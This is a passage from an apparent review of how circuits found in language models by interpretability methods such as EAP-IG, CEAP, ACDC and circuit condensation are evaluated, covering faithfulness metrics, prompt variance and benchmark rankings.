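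For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues had found the reverse, with higher scores when they ablated connections. The two studies used different metrics. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the logit difference can keep rising if the stricter test removes connections that were lowering it. Neither level of testing is always more lenient, but a circuit defined by its connections should at least be tested by ablating connections.

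### Which variation matters?

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* separates three ways in which circuits and their scores vary. The first appears when researchers repeat a search on new prompts from the same templates. The paper attributes some of this to how EAP-IG scores a connection. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K steps, and multiplies the total change in activation by the average gradient. The paper's alternative, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change during that step:

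EAP-IG score = (a_K − a₀) × (1/K) Σ gₖ

CEAP score = Σ gₖ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Suppose an activation stays at 0 during the first of two steps, where the gradient is 4, and rises to 1 during the second, where the gradient is 1. EAP-IG gives a score of 2.5, even though the activation didn't change while the gradient was 4. CEAP gives a score of 1. The researchers tested both methods on four GPT-2 and Pythia models, drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, while the two methods had similar faithfulness.

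Rewording the prompts causes the second kind of variation, which CEAP doesn't remove. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. The paper concludes that it may be impossible to find one complete circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* finds that circuits with little overlap can still do the same job, so low overlap alone doesn't establish separate mechanisms. The case for separate mechanisms would be stronger if circuits from one group of templates failed on the other. *Demystifying Variance* reports one such example, in which patching a circuit found on one sentence to encourage plural verbs made the model favour singular verbs on another.

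The third kind is the variation between single prompts that worried Miller and colleagues. Here the paper measures unfaithfulness, |1 − f|, where 0 is best. On one prompt, a circuit with 31 connections scored 0.267, but adding more connections raised the score to around 80. The worst scores tended to occur where the full model's output hardly changed between the corrupted and clean prompts, which made the denominator of f close to zero. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be larger on prompts where the model's response was strong.

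This explains how scores can reach thousands of percent without the circuit failing badly. It is less reassuring about prompts where the model has a clear preference and the circuit fails to reproduce it. Reporting the raw gap alongside the ratio would distinguish the two cases.

### Accuracy, KL and retained abilities side by side

*Circuit Condensation* changes the model to make the circuit smaller, so it uses several scores because one could easily mislead. The method repeatedly removes the least important connections and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, to reproduce the original model's output through the connections that remain. It keeps a cut only if task accuracy stays within 5 points of the full model's and perplexity on a set of other texts rises by no more than 5%.

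The experiments covered four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters, with three runs of each combination. The circuits were smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unmodified models in 30 of the 32 combinations, by a factor of 8.1 on average. These are the median results on new prompts, with KL measured from the adapted model with all its connections:

| Behaviour | Original model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | KL |
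|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 99.6% | 97.8% | 0.048 |
| Copying a repeated word | 96.5% | 95.1% | 0.081 |
| Docstring | 100% | 99.4% | 0.089 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 76.4% | 77.7% | 0.254 |

The agreement circuits are the most successful by accuracy, slightly outperforming the original models, but the least faithful by KL divergence. The paper suggests that ablating the rest of the model removes some distracting signals, which can improve the answer while changing the output distribution.

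A circuit can score well on accuracy and KL divergence but poorly on logit difference. In an earlier version of the experiment, which treated whole attention blocks as components, a 13-connection circuit in GPT-2 small chose the right name on 96% of IOI prompts and had a KL divergence of only 0.079 from the original model, but it recovered just 58% of the logit difference.

None of these scores could show that adaptation had weakened the models' other abilities. With every connection restored, the adapted models' perplexity on Wikipedia text was typically 9% higher than the originals', and about 70% higher in the worst case. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, fell by 5 to 7 points. The training procedure had checked perplexity at every cut, but on different texts. If it had applied the same 5% limit to the Wikipedia text, more than half of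 the combinations would have failed.

Small circuits make minimality testable, because every subset of their connections can be checked. Nineteen of the circuits had at most 13 connections, few enough for this test, and 11 of those 19 had no smaller subset that met the accuracy threshold. The worst had 12 connections, although three of them were enough to meet the threshold.

The condensed IOI circuit in GPT-2 small may be incomplete. It has 24 heads, including only 17 of the 26 that Wang and colleagues named, and it lacks three of the eight backup name movers. It also follows their proposed algorithm more closely than the original model does. Swapping the signal from the S-inhibition heads changed the answer as the algorithm predicts in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5% in unmodified GPT-2. Condensation may have removed other routes to the answer that the original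 model uses. If so, the circuit is a good account of one way to do the task, but not of everything the original model does.

### What a ranking of methods can show

Mueller and colleagues defend standard scores on practical grounds. Researchers who propose new search methods often choose their own tests, so it is hard to know whether the field is improving. The benchmark fixes the tasks, corrupted prompts, ablation and metric, and keeps some test prompts private. Any difference in score must then come from the search method or chance.

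Other researchers have already used the benchmark to compare methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that compared entries by CPR and CMD. One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), combined several search methods and achieved the best result on both scores. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compared RelP with older methods on Llama 3.1 using the older methods' CMD scores from the benchmark's paper, which would make little sense if each paper had used its own ablation.

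However, Mueller and colleagues' ranking may not hold for another task or circuit size. They did not rank ACDC, which did far better than EAP-IG on the copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. With equally small circuits in Pythia-1.4B, ACDC reached 88% accuracy and EAP-IG reached 2%. EAP-IG needed five times as many connections to reach 60%.

One reason such a weakness might not show up in CMD is that the score weights all circuit sizes equally, so half of the weight goes to circuits that contain more than half of the model. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they held 3% of the connections, and matched the model perfectly from then on, would have a CMD of 0.03, as good as EAP-IG's on GPT-2 small. But ACDC's circuits in Pythia-1.4B held only 2.8% of the connections, and at that size this method's circuits would recover nothing. Anyone who wants a circuit small enough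 to study should check the faithfulness at that size.

A ranking of methods also can't show which of one method's circuits to trust. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four search methods 30 times per task, then compared circuits of the same size from the same method. The circuit with the higher faithfulness score sometimes did worse on a separate behavioural comparison. Changing the ablation used in the faithfulness test changed how often this happened, and how much worse the higher-scoring circuit did, for the same circuits.

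Researchers can keep the common score for comparing methods and add other tests before accepting a particular circuit. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents software that runs six checks on a circuit, partly because faithfulness depends heavily on the ablation. For the IOI circuit, useful tests would include the raw logit difference on each prompt, the KL divergence from the full model, and a completeness test that removes the name movers from both the circuit and the full model.
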